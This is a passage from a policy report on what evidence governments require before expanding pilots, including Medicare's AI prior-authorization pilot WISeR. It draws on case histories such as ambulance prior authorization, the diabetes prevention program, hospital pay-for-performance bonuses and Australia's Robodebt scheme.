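This makes it fairly easy to compare two versions, because only the cases on which they disagree affect the difference in their error rates. Suppose the old and new software both decide 20,000 stored requests and disagree on 400. Experts review those 400 and find the new version right in 250 and the old one right in 150. The new version therefore makes 100 fewer mistakes, lowering the error rate by 0.5 percentage points. If the versions were equally accurate, chance would typically produce a gap of about √400 = 20, so the improvement is almost certainly real. But the new version also gets 150 cases wrong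 that the old one got right, and the agency should check whether these involve a particular group of people.

The agency should compare every update with the pilot version as well as with the previous version. Evaluators often accept a new version if it is worse than the old one by no more than a small margin. Chanda and colleagues used a margin of one percentage point when they tested whether adding sources reduced an AI's accuracy. If an agency applied that margin only to the previous version, ten updates could each lower accuracy by 0.8 points and still pass, leaving the system eight points less accurate than the pilot version.

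Stored cases can't show how a new version will perform on current ones, so the agency can run it silently, recording its answers without acting on them, as the Massachusetts hospitals did before deciding whether to use Epic's alarm. In the study by Wong and colleagues, hospitals switched to the new version and kept the old one running silently, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients.

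Silent running can't reveal how people will respond to the software's answers. An update that is no more accurate but cites sources more persuasively could lead reviewers to accept more of its mistakes. The agency would have to test reviewers again with the new version, though this might take weeks instead of years.

Evidence about patients' health takes longest to collect, but it can remain useful through many updates. If a pilot follows people who went without a spinal injection and counts how many later needed surgery, the result doesn't depend on which software denied the request. It remains a good guide unless a new version denies injections to a different kind of patient.

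## What evidence do governments require before a pilot expands?

CMS can expand WISeR from its first six states to the whole country under its pilot authority only if the pilot passes a legal test that Congress wrote in 2010 for changes in how Medicare pays for care. Newer US and EU rules deal specifically with AI, but they mostly cover what an agency or company must do before it starts using a system. They contain much less about the evidence needed to expand a pilot.

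### Medicare's three conditions

Section 1115A of the Social Security Act created the Innovation Center. Its text, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, sets three conditions for expanding a pilot:

- The health secretary expects the expansion either to save money while care stays at least as good, or to make care better at no extra cost.
- The CMS Chief Actuary certifies that the expansion would reduce net program spending, or at least not increase it.
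- The secretary finds that the expansion would not deny or limit coverage or benefits.

All three concern the expansion, so good results in the pilot aren't enough. GAO reports that the actuaries start from the pilot's evaluation, add other evidence, and consider how the expanded program would differ, for example in its participants or patients. Their conclusion may therefore differ from the evaluators'.

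The "net" figure includes bonuses. In the joint replacement pilot, spending on claims fell by about $800 per episode, but Medicare paid the money back to hospitals as bonuses, so the drop in claims spending alone would not have justified expansion. The net figure excludes costs to other people, such as doctors' paperwork.

A program that improves care but raises spending fails this test, however large the improvement. England's Advancing Quality program, which seemed at first to produce health gains worth ten times its cost, would have had to recover that cost through savings elsewhere to pass. Congress's original wording was even stricter, accepting better quality only if spending also fell. An amendment in the same act created the current rule, which accepts better quality if spending does not rise, and added the condition on coverage.

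The law doesn't specify how sure the secretary must be about quality. Evaluators have to examine quality, including outcomes for individual patients, but even a pilot with 20,000 people per arm can miss a serious rise in harm. The secretary could then take the lack of a clear difference as evidence that quality hadn't fallen.

For WISeR, the condition on coverage may be the most disputed. CMS argues that the pilot leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged, and an earlier pilot of prior authorization for ambulance rides met this condition. Opponents could reply that the law also protects the "provision" of benefits, which wrongful denials and two-month waits limit even if the rules stay the same. Courts are unlikely to settle this, because the law bars them from reviewing decisions about expansion.

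Similar criteria apply while a pilot is running. The secretary must change or end it unless he expects it to save money without reducing quality, or to improve quality without raising spending, and the actuary must certify the expected effect on spending. But the law sets no deadline for these decisions.

### What a 90 to 95% likelihood means

Officials in the actuary's office told GAO that they would certify a pilot if they estimated a 90 to 95% likelihood that the expanded program would reduce federal spending, although the law doesn't specify a percentage.

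To see what this demands, let m be the expected saving per person and s the standard deviation of the uncertainty around it. If that uncertainty follows a bell curve, the likelihood of a saving is

Φ(m/s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A likelihood of 90% requires m to be at least 1.28 times s, and 95% requires about 1.64 times.

Suppose a pilot finds a net saving of $50 per person, with a standard deviation of $35 from chance. The actuaries expect the saving to be $10 smaller nationwide, because the volunteers in the pilot were unusually capable, but this adjustment has its own standard deviation of $30. If the two sources of uncertainty are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(35² + 30²), or about $46. The table shows how the likelihood changes:

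| | Expected saving | Standard deviation | Likelihood of a saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the pilot | $50 | $35 | 92% |
| Nationwide | $40 | $46 | 81% |
| Nationwide, after a pilot four times as large | $40 | $35 | 88% |
| Nationwide, if the pilot's effect were known exactly | $40 | $30 | 91% |

The pilot's own result passes the 90% threshold, but the national forecast does not. Quadrupling the number of participants would halve the uncertainty from chance but still leave the forecast below the threshold. Even measuring the pilot perfectly would barely be enough, because most of the remaining doubt is about how the rest of the country differs from the pilot. Testing the program in a few less capable places would reduce that doubt more than adding volunteers.

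The actuaries' own calculations may be more complicated. Their threshold also concerns only whether the program saves money, so a tiny saving can pass if it is certain enough.

### Four expansions from 70 pilots

By January 2025, the Innovation Center had tested 70 pilots, and four had passed. Because 24 were still running, a fairer pass rate is four of the 46 that had finished, or about 9%. GAO notes that three other pilots also saved money but did not expand, for reasons including limited participation.

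Improved quality has never been CMS's main reason for expanding a pilot. CMS says it designed the first decade of pilots chiefly to cut spending. Evaluators also relied on insurance claims, which record the services patients received but little about their experience. By 2024, CMS was developing a strategy that included setting quality goals earlier and asking patients for more information.

The actuaries' threshold may be another reason. Suppose a program improves care and its expected effect on spending is exactly zero. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is only a 50% chance that spending would not rise. If the actuaries want 90% confidence here too, a program whose savings estimate has a standard deviation of $35 per person must be expected to save about $45 per person. The law allows programs that improve quality at no extra cost to expand, but in practice such a program may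 need to show savings anyway.

The low pass rate doesn't mean the test is too strict. Most of Medicare's earlier pilots hadn't reduced spending either, so a high pass rate would be suspicious. In a review of the Innovation Center's first decade, CBO (2023) counted 49 pilots with published evaluations, six of which had statistically significant savings. If none of the 49 had any effect, about one would still show such savings by chance, so most of the six results are probably real, though perhaps not all.

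CBO, the Congressional Budget Office, also estimated what the center had cost. It chose one result from each pilot's evaluation, including results that were not statistically significant, and added them up. Leaving out the insignificant ones could have biased the total. The table compares the result with what CBO would have predicted using its method from 2010:

| 2011–2020 | Prediction using the 2010 method | Estimate in 2023 |
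|---|---|---|
| Cost of running the center and its pilots | $7.5 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Reduction in spending on benefits | $10.3 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Net effect on federal spending | $2.8 billion saved | $5.4 billion added |

The net cost was about 0.1% of Medicare spending. CBO's forecast of the cost of running the pilots was close, but it expected four times the savings they produced. It had assumed the center would keep finding and expanding successful pilots at a steady rate, but certifications became rarer after the first two. Nearly all the pilots were also voluntary, so selection and dropouts may have reduced the savings. Some hospitals were in several pilots at once and faced conflicting incentives.

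The $5.4 billion doesn't count any improvement in patients' health. It also excludes wider changes in health care, such as spillovers to patients with other insurance, and savings from the Medicare Shared Savings Program, a permanent program whose design draws on the center's pilots. It may also omit some general overhead, which would make the true cost higher.

By CBO's figures, certified pilots saved about $2.6 billion over the decade, while pilots that never passed the test cost about $8.0 billion, including the cost of running them. Much of the $5.4 billion net cost therefore went to finding out what didn't work. CBO expects certified pilots to save $6.8 billion in the second decade, when they will have longer to operate. The center would then add only about $1.3 billion to federal spending.

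### Ways around the test

A policy can become permanent without its pilot passing the test for expansion. Congress can adopt the policy by law, on whatever evidence it likes. CMS can also move parts of a pilot into permanent programs. One pilot gave small and rural groups of doctors and hospitals money up front to invest in staff and equipment. CMS never certified the pilot for expansion, but according to GAO, CMS added up-front payments to the Shared Savings Program in 2023. This was reasonable because the pilot had saved money, but a feature that worked in one program won't necessarily work in another.

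CMS can also follow a pilot with a revised version. Nine of the 24 pilots running in January 2025 were successors of this kind, two of them expanded versions of pilots that had passed. A second trial is often the right response to an unclear result, but it can also keep a policy going for a long time. The Innovation Center began its own tests of bundled payments for hospital episodes in 2013, replaced those pilots with a revised one in 2018, and started a compulsory successor in January 2026, although none of its bundled payment pilots has passed the test.

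The pilot itself can also grow. Under Section 1115A, the secretary "may elect" to limit a test to certain areas, which implies that a test can cover the whole country. The law sets no maximum size, and courts can't review the scope CMS chooses. CMS has already said it may add regions and services to WISeR. If it described those additions as part of the test, many more patients could come under AI review before anyone had certified any savings.

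Congress has set an earlier budget test for pilots in Medicaid, the insurance program for people with low incomes that states run jointly with the federal government. CMS's *Budget Neutrality* describes a law that, from January 2027, bars the secretary from approving a state's Medicaid pilot until the Chief Actuary certifies that it isn't expected to increase federal spending. By contrast, the secretary can't require Innovation Center pilots to be budget neutral at the start. The Medicaid rule protects the budget sooner, but it relies on a forecast made before the pilot has produced any evidence. The actuaries told GAO that their forecasts for proposed Innovation Center pilots are very uncertain at that stage.

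### What US agencies must show before using AI

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which governs how federal agencies use AI. Its main safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for allocating care in public insurance or detecting fraud against government services.

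Before using a high-impact system, an agency has to test it in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use. If the vendor won't share its software, the agency can send the vendor test cases and check the answers. The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and possible effects on people's rights. The assessment has to compare the system's expected benefit with what the agency's existing process achieves. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.

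Once the system is in use, the agency must also monitor it, train the staff who work with it, and give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. If a high-impact system doesn't meet the requirements, the agency must stop using it.

M-25-21 sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require a comparison group. An agency could meet the requirements by testing a system on stored cases, with no evidence about what happens to people after a denial. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations, but the agency must publish a summary of each waiver.

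Pilots are exempt from these requirements if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer approves them. Where possible, the agency should still apply the safeguards and let people opt in and out. The exemption is sensible because a full assessment before a small trial would have to rely on guesses about effects that the trial could measure, and the extra work might discourage agencies from running trials at all.

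But OMB doesn't define "limited", so the chief AI officer could decide that six states and six years qualify. An exempt pilot also doesn't have to collect the evidence that the agency will need later. An agency could finish a pilot and lose the exemption before discovering that it never measured how its old process performed.

The memorandum comes closest to addressing national expansion in its definition of a "significant modification", which includes a major change in the context or scope of a system's use that makes earlier evaluations misleading. In its impact assessment, the agency must explain how it will reassess the system after such a change. A move from one state to 50 could well qualify, as could a software update or a cut in review time. The agency itself judges whether a change is large enough to qualify.

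It also judges whether the AI is a "principal basis" for a decision. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) describes how the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, interprets the phrase. In August, OPM told agencies that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the result. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool can strongly influence who gets a job and still be exempt from the safeguards.

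CMS could make the same argument about denials in WISeR, because a clinician must review each one. The argument is weaker for approvals, which the AI can issue alone. Even for denials, the argument depends on whether clinicians reach their own conclusions. The physicians in Chanda's experiment often gave up a correct answer when the AI offered a wrong one. An agency could use a pilot to measure how often its reviewers do this before claiming that human review makes the safeguards unnecessary.

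OMB's list of memoranda through June 2026 includes no successor to M-25-21. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a later memorandum about language models, refers agencies to M-25-21, and OPM was still applying M-25-21 in August.

### Testing AI on the public in Europe

The EU's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include many that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. Before putting such a system on the market, the Act allows companies to develop and test it in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting supervised by a regulator. Companies can also test it in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, under Article 60.

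As adopted in 2024, Article 60 requires a national regulator to approve the test plan. Participants must give informed consent, with an exception for some law enforcement tests. The test can last six months, and the company can extend it by up to six more. Staff must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

These conditions protect participants but limit what a test can reveal. Because participants must consent, they are volunteers, who may differ from everyone else. A test limited to a year at most will miss many slow effects, such as the interval cancers in Sweden's breast-screening trial, which took up to two years to appear. The requirement that decisions be reversible works for testing software that flags benefit applications, because staff can check every flag before acting on it, but it leaves little room to study what happens to patients who go without an operation,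 because nobody can undo the months they spent in pain.

These limits are reasonable for a new system, but it would be a mistake to treat a successful six-month test as evidence about national use. Article 60 also applies only before a system goes on the market. If a government buys a system that is already on sale and tries it in three regions, the Act has no separate test for expanding it nationwide.

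Many of the other duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026. It postponed the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Those uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products will follow in August 2028.

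According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment also strengthened sandboxes and real-world testing. Companies therefore have more ways to test high-risk systems and more time before they must meet the full requirements. An agency that began using AI to review benefit claims in early 2027 would not yet have to follow the Act's high-risk rules, though data protection and discrimination law would still apply.

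### Which rules ask about national results?

The table compares the three sets of rules. The last column describes the EU's high-risk rules as they will apply after the delay:

| | Medicare's expansion test | M-25-21 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Health secretary, with the Chief Actuary on spending | Officials of the agency using the AI | A regulator approves real-world tests; for most listed uses, the company certifies its own system |
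| Outcome judged | Net program spending, quality of care, coverage | Expected benefits, costs, and effects on rights and safety | Compliance with safety and rights requirements |
| Confidence demanded | 90–95% likelihood of savings in practice; none stated for quality | None stated | No general figure |
| Independence of evaluation | CMS is responsible and usually hires outside evaluators | A reviewer inside the agency who didn't develop the system | Outside assessment for only some systems |
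| Publication | Evaluation results | List of AI uses and summaries of waivers, but not necessarily impact assessments | Basic details of most listed systems, but usually not of tests |
| Duties after expansion | Reports to Congress on the center's work every two years | Monitoring, appeals, and reassessment after major changes | Monitoring and reports of serious incidents |
| Must anyone predict whether a pilot's result will hold nationally? | Yes | No | No |

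Only Medicare's test requires officials to predict what a pilot would do at national scale, and they apply a numerical standard only to spending. The secretary must also judge quality nationwide, but can do so with much weaker evidence. An organisation could meet every requirement of M-25-21 or the AI Act without estimating how a pilot's result would change elsewhere.

The AI rules in M-25-21 require more follow-up after launch than Section 1115A does. Agencies must keep checking a high-impact system and watch for changes in the software or how people use it. Section 1115A requires an evaluation of each pilot but doesn't explicitly require another once the program is nationwide. CMS may choose to carry one out, as it did for a diabetes prevention program.

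Medicare's test also applies to a program as a whole. If WISeR saved money without reducing quality or coverage, CMS could expand it even if the new approval requirement, rather than the AI, produced all the savings. M-25-21 requires an agency to compare a high-impact AI system with its existing process, but the agency can base the comparison on expected benefits. Neither rule would require CMS to test human reviewers and AI-assisted reviewers on the same services before expanding the program nationwide.

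## What happened when earlier pilots went national?

Two of the pilots that passed Medicare's test for expansion had very different results nationwide. Prior authorization for routine ambulance rides probably kept saving money, while a diabetes prevention program attracted only about 9,000 people in six years. Other programs went national without having to pass such a test. Congress extended hospital bonuses to most of the country, and Australia's government expanded an automated debt-collection system that turned out to be illegal.

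### Ambulance rides that needed approval

Medicare pays for an ambulance to a routine appointment only if the patient's condition rules out other transport. Some people on dialysis, which cleans the blood when the kidneys fail, qualify. Many who didn't qualify rode in ambulances anyway, and companies billed Medicare. *Ambulance Taxis* (Eliason, League and colleagues, 2025) counts 37.5 million regular rides to and from dialysis between 2003 and 2017, costing $7.7 billion.

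In December 2014, CMS began the Repetitive, Scheduled Non-Emergent Ambulance Transport (RSNAT) pilot in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and South Carolina. Ambulance companies had to ask for approval or accept a review of each claim before payment. WISeR gives doctors the same choice, but Medicare's regular contractors did the reviews in RSNAT, and no vendor earned a share of the savings.

In April 2015, four months after the pilot began and a month before CMS hired evaluators, Congress passed a law adding five more states and the District of Columbia from January 2016. According to CMS's *Supporting Statement Part A*, the same law required national expansion if the pilot passed the Innovation Center's test. The first evaluation came out in February 2018, and the Chief Actuary certified the expansion a month later. He wrote that savings would far exceed administrative costs even under the most conservative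 assumptions. The health secretary took another 14 months to make the remaining findings, and the pandemic then delayed the rollout until December 2021.

The evaluators studied patients with kidney failure or severe pressure ulcers, who accounted for more than 85% of the rides. They compared the pilot states with 13 others, matched on use of the rides, the supply of ambulance companies and the rural share of the population. *Evaluation of the Medicare Prior Authorization Model for Repetitive Scheduled Non-Emergent Ambulance* (Asher, Contreary and Coopersmith, 2020), their second report, used data through 2018. The share of patients who used the rides in a given quarter had fallen by 63%, and spending on the rides by 72%. Emergency visits, unplanned hospital stays and deaths had not risen.

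People who miss dialysis can become seriously ill within days, so widespread harm would probably have shown up in hospital records. This finding is therefore more reassuring than a similar one would be for WISeR's back injections, where harm may be slower and may never lead to a hospital stay. Eliason's team also found no effect on patients' health, but some dialysis staff reported delayed or missed treatments. CMS's *Prior Authorization Model For Repetitive Scheduled Non-Emergent Ambulance Transport (RSNAT)* shows that total Medicare spending rose 1.2% among patients who had only pressure ulcers, even though spending on their rides fell by half. Some of these patients may have needed more of other kinds of care.

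The final evaluation, Asher, Contreary and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Medicare Prior Authorization Model for Repetitive Scheduled Non-Emergent Ambulance*, added another year of data and put the savings on rides at $746 million. It also compared the two groups of states. The first row of this table comes from the earlier report:

| | First three states | States added by Congress |
|---|---|---|
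| Patients using the rides each quarter before the pilot | 10.1% | 4.7% |
| Fall in spending on the rides | 74% | 64% |
| Saving per patient per quarter | $481 | $112 |
| Ambulance companies that had left by the end of the first year | 45% | 13% |

The percentage reduction was similar in both groups, but the saving per patient was more than four times as large in the first group. CMS had chosen the three states in that group because they used the rides so heavily. The companies that left those states were mostly small and depended on the rides for much of their income, and the remaining companies could meet demand. Asher and colleagues considered the second group, which Congress had added with almost no evidence, a more realistic guide to a national program.

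The program now covers the whole country, but its national effect is hard to measure. CMS's *Prior Authorization and Pre-Claim Review Program Stats for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) shows that spending on the rides fell from $164 million in the half-year before the expansion to $81 million in the half-year to September 2024. Spending had been falling before the expansion too, so the size of the effect depends on what would have happened without it:

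| Assumed trend without the expansion | Expected spending, April–September 2024 | How far actual spending fell short |
|---|---|---|
| No further fall | $164 million | 51% |
| Same yearly rate of fall as in the three years before | $115 million | 30% |
| Same rate as in the last year before | $89 million | 9% |

The effect is unlikely to be near the lowest figure, because spending fell by 40% in the year of the rollout, compared with 18% the year before. But people with kidney failure had gained a general right to join Medicare Advantage plans in 2021. As they switched to those plans, traditional Medicare would have paid for fewer rides even without prior authorization.

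CMS could have measured the effect better. It introduced the requirement in five groups of states over eight months, so it could have temporarily compared states that had the requirement with those still waiting. Eliason's team had used the pilot's earlier steps this way, and he told the University of Utah's *Regulate Before or Litigate After* that the staggered rollout was "vital" to the research. But CMS had decided not to evaluate the program beyond 2019 because it already had enough evidence to justify expanding it.

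The figures for 2024 also suggest that paperwork still causes many refusals. Reviewers approved 72% of requests. When ambulance companies appealed a denied claim, they won 45% of the time, most often because they sent documents that had been missing.

### The diabetes classes that few people joined

The pilot for the Medicare Diabetes Prevention Program tested group classes on diet and exercise for people at high risk of type 2 diabetes. The YMCA, a community organisation with gyms across the US, ran it with an $11.9 million award from CMS. Participants attended 16 weekly sessions, then monthly ones, and aimed to lose at least 5% of their weight.

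As CMS's Chief Actuary, Spitalnic certified the expansion in *Certification of Medicare Diabetes Prevention Program* (2016), though he called the evaluation results "very preliminary". Evaluators had estimated savings of $2,650 per participant over the first five quarters, before subtracting the cost of the classes. They had used billing codes to find a comparison group, whereas participants had qualified through their weight and blood tests. Also, 38% of participants had received a diabetes diagnosis at some point, which should have made them ineligible. Without them, the estimated savings fell by about half but remained statistically significant.

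The timing of the savings was another reason for caution. Preventing diabetes should save money mostly in later years, when people avoid complications. Large savings in the first year or so could mean that the classes quickly improved people's health in other ways, or that the people who signed up were already more motivated than the comparison group.

The evidence that this kind of program can prevent diabetes was much better. In a randomised trial that began in 1996, it reduced new cases by 58% after about three years. But that trial cost $2,780 per participant, offered private sessions led mostly by dietitians, and enrolled people with an average age of 51. Medicare planned to pay at most $450 per person in the first year for group classes, whose coaches needed only a high school diploma and about 30 hours of training.

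Spitalnic's office also built its own projection, which initially showed a small net cost, mainly because participants might live longer and so use Medicare for longer. CMS had decided a month earlier not to count such costs, and Spitalnic cites Conway's memo *Actuarial Certification of Prevention Models* (2016) for that decision. This was reasonable, because otherwise a program could fail the test because it saved lives. Spitalnic certified the expansion in March 2016 and, as he explains in *Recertification of the Medicare Diabetes Prevention Program Expansion* (2017), did so again after CMS revised the terms.

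The national program began in April 2018. This table compares it with the pilot, using the certification and the final evaluation, Jacobs, Romaire and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the Medicare Diabetes Prevention Program (MDPP)*:

| | Pilot | National program |
|---|---|---|
| Period | February 2013 to March 2015 | April 2018 to March 2024 |
| Participants | 6,874 | 9,015 |
| New participants per month | About 275 | About 125 |
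| Who ran the classes | YMCA | 357 organisations that enrolled at least one person |
| Funding | $11.9 million award | Payments for attendance and weight loss |

The pilot had recruited people more than twice as fast as the national program, even though CMS (2016) lists only eight states in which it operated. The pandemic disrupted the national program two years after it began, but CMS then allowed online classes. A more lasting problem was that few organisations took part. By April 2024, only 414 of the 1,139 qualified organisations had applied and won approval. Their classes also tended to be in areas where diabetes was less common.

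Medicare's low payments are a likely reason. The pilot award came to about $1,700 for each person who had joined by March 2015, although it also covered hiring and training coaches, and people who joined later. Open Minds' *Provider Costs To Deliver Medicare Diabetes Prevention Program May Exceed Reimbursements* cites estimates that the national program cost organisations about $800 per participant a year and that Medicare paid them an average of $139. CMS has since raised its payments, to a maximum of $768 per person in 2024.

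People who did join attended an average of 18 sessions, according to RTI International's *Evaluation of the Medicare Diabetes Prevention Program*, so the classes seem to have held their interest. The pilot had tested whether the classes could help people, but not whether organisations would offer them at the price Medicare planned to pay. CMS could have tested that by paying a few dozen ordinary organisations the proposed rates for a year.

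Spitalnic's forecast may still have been right, because a program this small could hardly raise Medicare's spending, though it couldn't save much either. If Medicare saved half of the original $2,650 on each of the 9,015 participants, the total would be about $12 million over six years, roughly what the pilot cost. The final evaluation covers enrolment, attendance, weight loss and new cases of diabetes, but has no chapter on spending.

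### Bonuses that raised scores but didn't save lives

In 2003, CMS and Premier, an alliance of hospitals, began a pilot that paid bonuses for good care. About 250 hospitals volunteered. Those in the top tenth for a condition received an extra 2% on their payments for that condition, and those in the next tenth received 1%. Most of the measures recorded whether staff had taken recommended steps, such as giving aspirin to patients with heart attacks.

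*Public Reporting and Pay for Performance in Hospital Quality Improvement* (Lindenauer et al., 2007) compared 207 hospitals in the pilot with 406 that published their scores but received no bonuses. Over two years, scores at the pilot hospitals rose by 2.6 to 4.1 percentage points more than at the others. But *Effects of the Premier Hospital Quality Incentive Demonstration on Medicare Patient Mortality and Cost* (Ryan, 2009) found no significant effect on deaths or costs.

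Congress made hospital bonuses national in the 2010 health reform law. From October 2012, Medicare withheld 1% (later 2%) of its standard payments to about 3,000 hospitals and distributed the money according to their scores.

The strongest evidence on deaths in the pilot came after the law had passed. *The Long-Term Effect of Premier Pay for Performance on Patient Outcomes* (Jha, Joynt and colleagues, 2012) studied more than six million patients at 252 pilot hospitals and 3,363 others. At the start, 12.3% of patients at the pilot hospitals and 12.4% at the others died within 30 days of admission. After six years, the rates were 11.8% and 11.7%. The confidence interval for the final difference ran from 0.30 percentage points in the pilot hospitals' favour to 0.46 against them, so the pilot could at best have had a small benefit.

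*The Effect of Pay-for-Performance in Hospitals* (Werner et al., 2011) found that even the Premier hospitals' advantage in scores had disappeared by the fifth year because other hospitals had caught up. England's Advancing Quality program, which copied Premier's design, also lost its early lead in reducing mortality.

*Changes in Hospital Quality Associated with Hospital Value-Based Purchasing* (Ryan, Krinsky and colleagues, 2017) then evaluated the national program. Nearly every large hospital was in it, so the comparison group had to be small rural hospitals, which were exempt. The study found no significant improvement in recommended care, patients' experience, or deaths from heart attacks and heart failure. Deaths from pneumonia fell by 0.43 percentage points more than in the comparison group. Chance is unlikely to explain that result, even though the study tested five outcomes, but small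 rural hospitals may have been following a different trend.

The pilot had predicted the national result quite well, since neither program clearly reduced deaths overall. But officials had mistakenly relied on the pilot's scores rather than its results on deaths. The scores showed that staff took and recorded the recommended steps more often, and officials assumed that patients would benefit.

### Robodebt

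Australia's Robodebt scheme was an automated system that used fixed rules, rather than learning from data, to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. The government announced it in the May 2015 budget and expected large savings.

Welfare recipients reported their income every two weeks, but the tax office mostly held yearly totals. When the figures didn't match, the welfare agency asked the person to explain the difference, sometimes years later. If they didn't reply or couldn't produce old payslips, the system divided their yearly income evenly across the year and calculated a debt.

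An example with invented figures shows why this was wrong. A woman earns $1,500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the next 13. The benefit is $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. She has no income while on benefits, so she is entitled to the full $500. The system averages her $19,500 over all 26 fortnights and treats her as having earned $750 in each. At that income she would be entitled to only $175, so the system calculates an overpayment of $325 a fortnight, or $4,225 over 13 fortnights, when she actually owes nothing.

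The agency introduced the scheme in stages, starting in mid-2015 with staff doing much of the work by hand. In July 2016 it released the online version to a limited group, and the full rollout followed in September. These trials could show whether the system matched records, sent letters and registered debts, but by those measures a false debt of $4,225 counted as a success. The trials could show whether the debts were real only if someone compared the averages with payslips or employers' records.

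Before the scheme, staff looked into about 20,000 such mismatches a year. By late 2016, the system was starting reviews of about 20,000 a week. Staff could no longer check each case, and people had to prove that they didn't owe the money.

In its July 2023 *Report*, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention that new legislation would be needed. From 2017, tribunal members rejected debts based on averaging. The agency didn't appeal, so the cases never reached the higher level of the tribunal, which publishes its decisions. In 2018 an outside law firm advised that the method was unlawful, and officials left the advice in draft.

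The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019. A federal court later found that it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from 433,000 people. The Royal Commission heard from families of people who died by suicide after the agency pursued them for debts. The government at one point expected the scheme to save nearly A$4.8 billion, but according to the commission it cost A$565 million more than it saved.

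A longer or larger trial of the same kind wouldn't have prevented this. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, and its report, *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising and Recovery System*, recommended more user testing and a more gradual rollout for similar projects in future. Those changes would have made the letters clearer and the website easier to use, but the debts would still have been unlawful. Officials needed a firm legal opinion, which they could have obtained before the trial began, and a check of a few hundred debts against payslips.

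### When the government takes over from a charity

The diabetes pilot tested classes run by one organisation, and the national program depended on hundreds of others. An experiment in Kenya measured how much changing who runs a program can matter. Earlier trials run by charities had found that pupils learned more when schools hired extra teachers on short-term contracts. In 2010, the Kenyan government was about to hire 18,000 such teachers.

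*Experimental Evidence on Scaling up Education Reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial run with the government and World Vision, an international charity. The researchers randomly divided 192 schools across the country into three equal groups. In one, World Vision managed the hiring and payment of an extra teacher. In another, the government did so under an identical contract. The third got no extra teacher.

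Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's schools, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to the 57th percentile, but didn't rise in the government's schools. The researchers had assigned schools at random, so differences between the schools are unlikely to explain the gap. Measurable differences between the teachers also explained little of it.

The researchers point to the government's slower implementation and to opposition from the teachers' union, which fought the short-term contracts and demanded permanent jobs. Teachers hired by the government had reason to expect to keep their jobs however they performed, so the same contract gave them less incentive to work hard. A pilot run only by the charity would have missed this, because the union had little reason to fight a trial in a few dozen schools.

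The experiment doesn't show that governments always deliver programs badly. Medicare's regular contractors ran both the ambulance pilot and the national version, which may be one reason the program still seemed to work after it expanded.

### Why officials expand early

Budgets often force a decision before the evidence is ready. Australia's government had counted on Robodebt's savings before the first trial started, so stopping the scheme would have left a gap in the budget. A pilot's end date can also force a decision. CMS extended the ambulance pilot a year at a time in 2017, 2018 and 2019, when the alternative was to let companies go back to billing for rides without approval.

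Early good news is another reason. Officials naturally want to expand the pilots with the best results, but those are also the ones most likely to have been lucky. Imagine many pilots whose true savings average zero, with a standard deviation of $20 per person, and whose estimates have a standard error of $35. If both follow bell curves, the average true saving among pilots that report $50 is

50 × 20² / (20² + 35²) ≈ $12.

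Officials who expand a program because it reported $50 should therefore expect a worse result after the expansion, even if the evaluators made no mistakes. A second trial of the same program would give a fairer estimate, because officials would not have chosen the program based on that trial's result.

Companies can also gain from expansion. Premier sold its members the data service they needed to join the bonus pilot. An AI vendor that earns a share of savings, as in WISeR, will earn more if the program covers more states. Such companies have more reason to publicise good results than bad ones, though that doesn't make their evidence wrong.

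The best argument for expanding early is that delay can be expensive. In *Ambulance Taxis*, a summary of their study for Microeconomic Insights, Eliason and colleagues calculate that Medicare would have saved about $4.8 billion by requiring approval for ambulance rides nationwide from 2003, at a cost of less than $30 million a year. During the wait after certification, from April 2018 to September 2021, Medicare spent about $800 million more on the rides than it would have at the 2024 rate. Not all of that was avoidable, since some of the later drop in spending had other causes.

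A simple calculation shows when it makes sense to go ahead. Let p be the chance that a program works, b its yearly benefit if it does, and h the yearly harm if it doesn't. Better evidence will arrive in w years, and shutting down a failed national program will take another r years. Expanding now is the better bet if

p × b × w > (1 − p) × h × (w + r).

The table applies this to two invented programs. Both have an 80% chance of working, and better evidence will arrive in two years:

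| | Ride approval | Automated debt collection |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit if it works | $100 million | $100 million |
| Yearly harm if it doesn't | $30 million | $500 million |
| Extra time needed to shut it down | 1 year | 3 years |
| Expected gain from expanding now | $160 million | $160 million |
| Expected loss from expanding now | $18 million | $500 million |

CMS had good reason to expand the ambulance program sooner than it did, at least until the pandemic made new paperwork a bad idea. By early 2018, the program had sharply reduced spending in two groups of states, and patients who missed dialysis would probably have appeared in hospital records within weeks. Companies could also resubmit a refused request as often as they liked.

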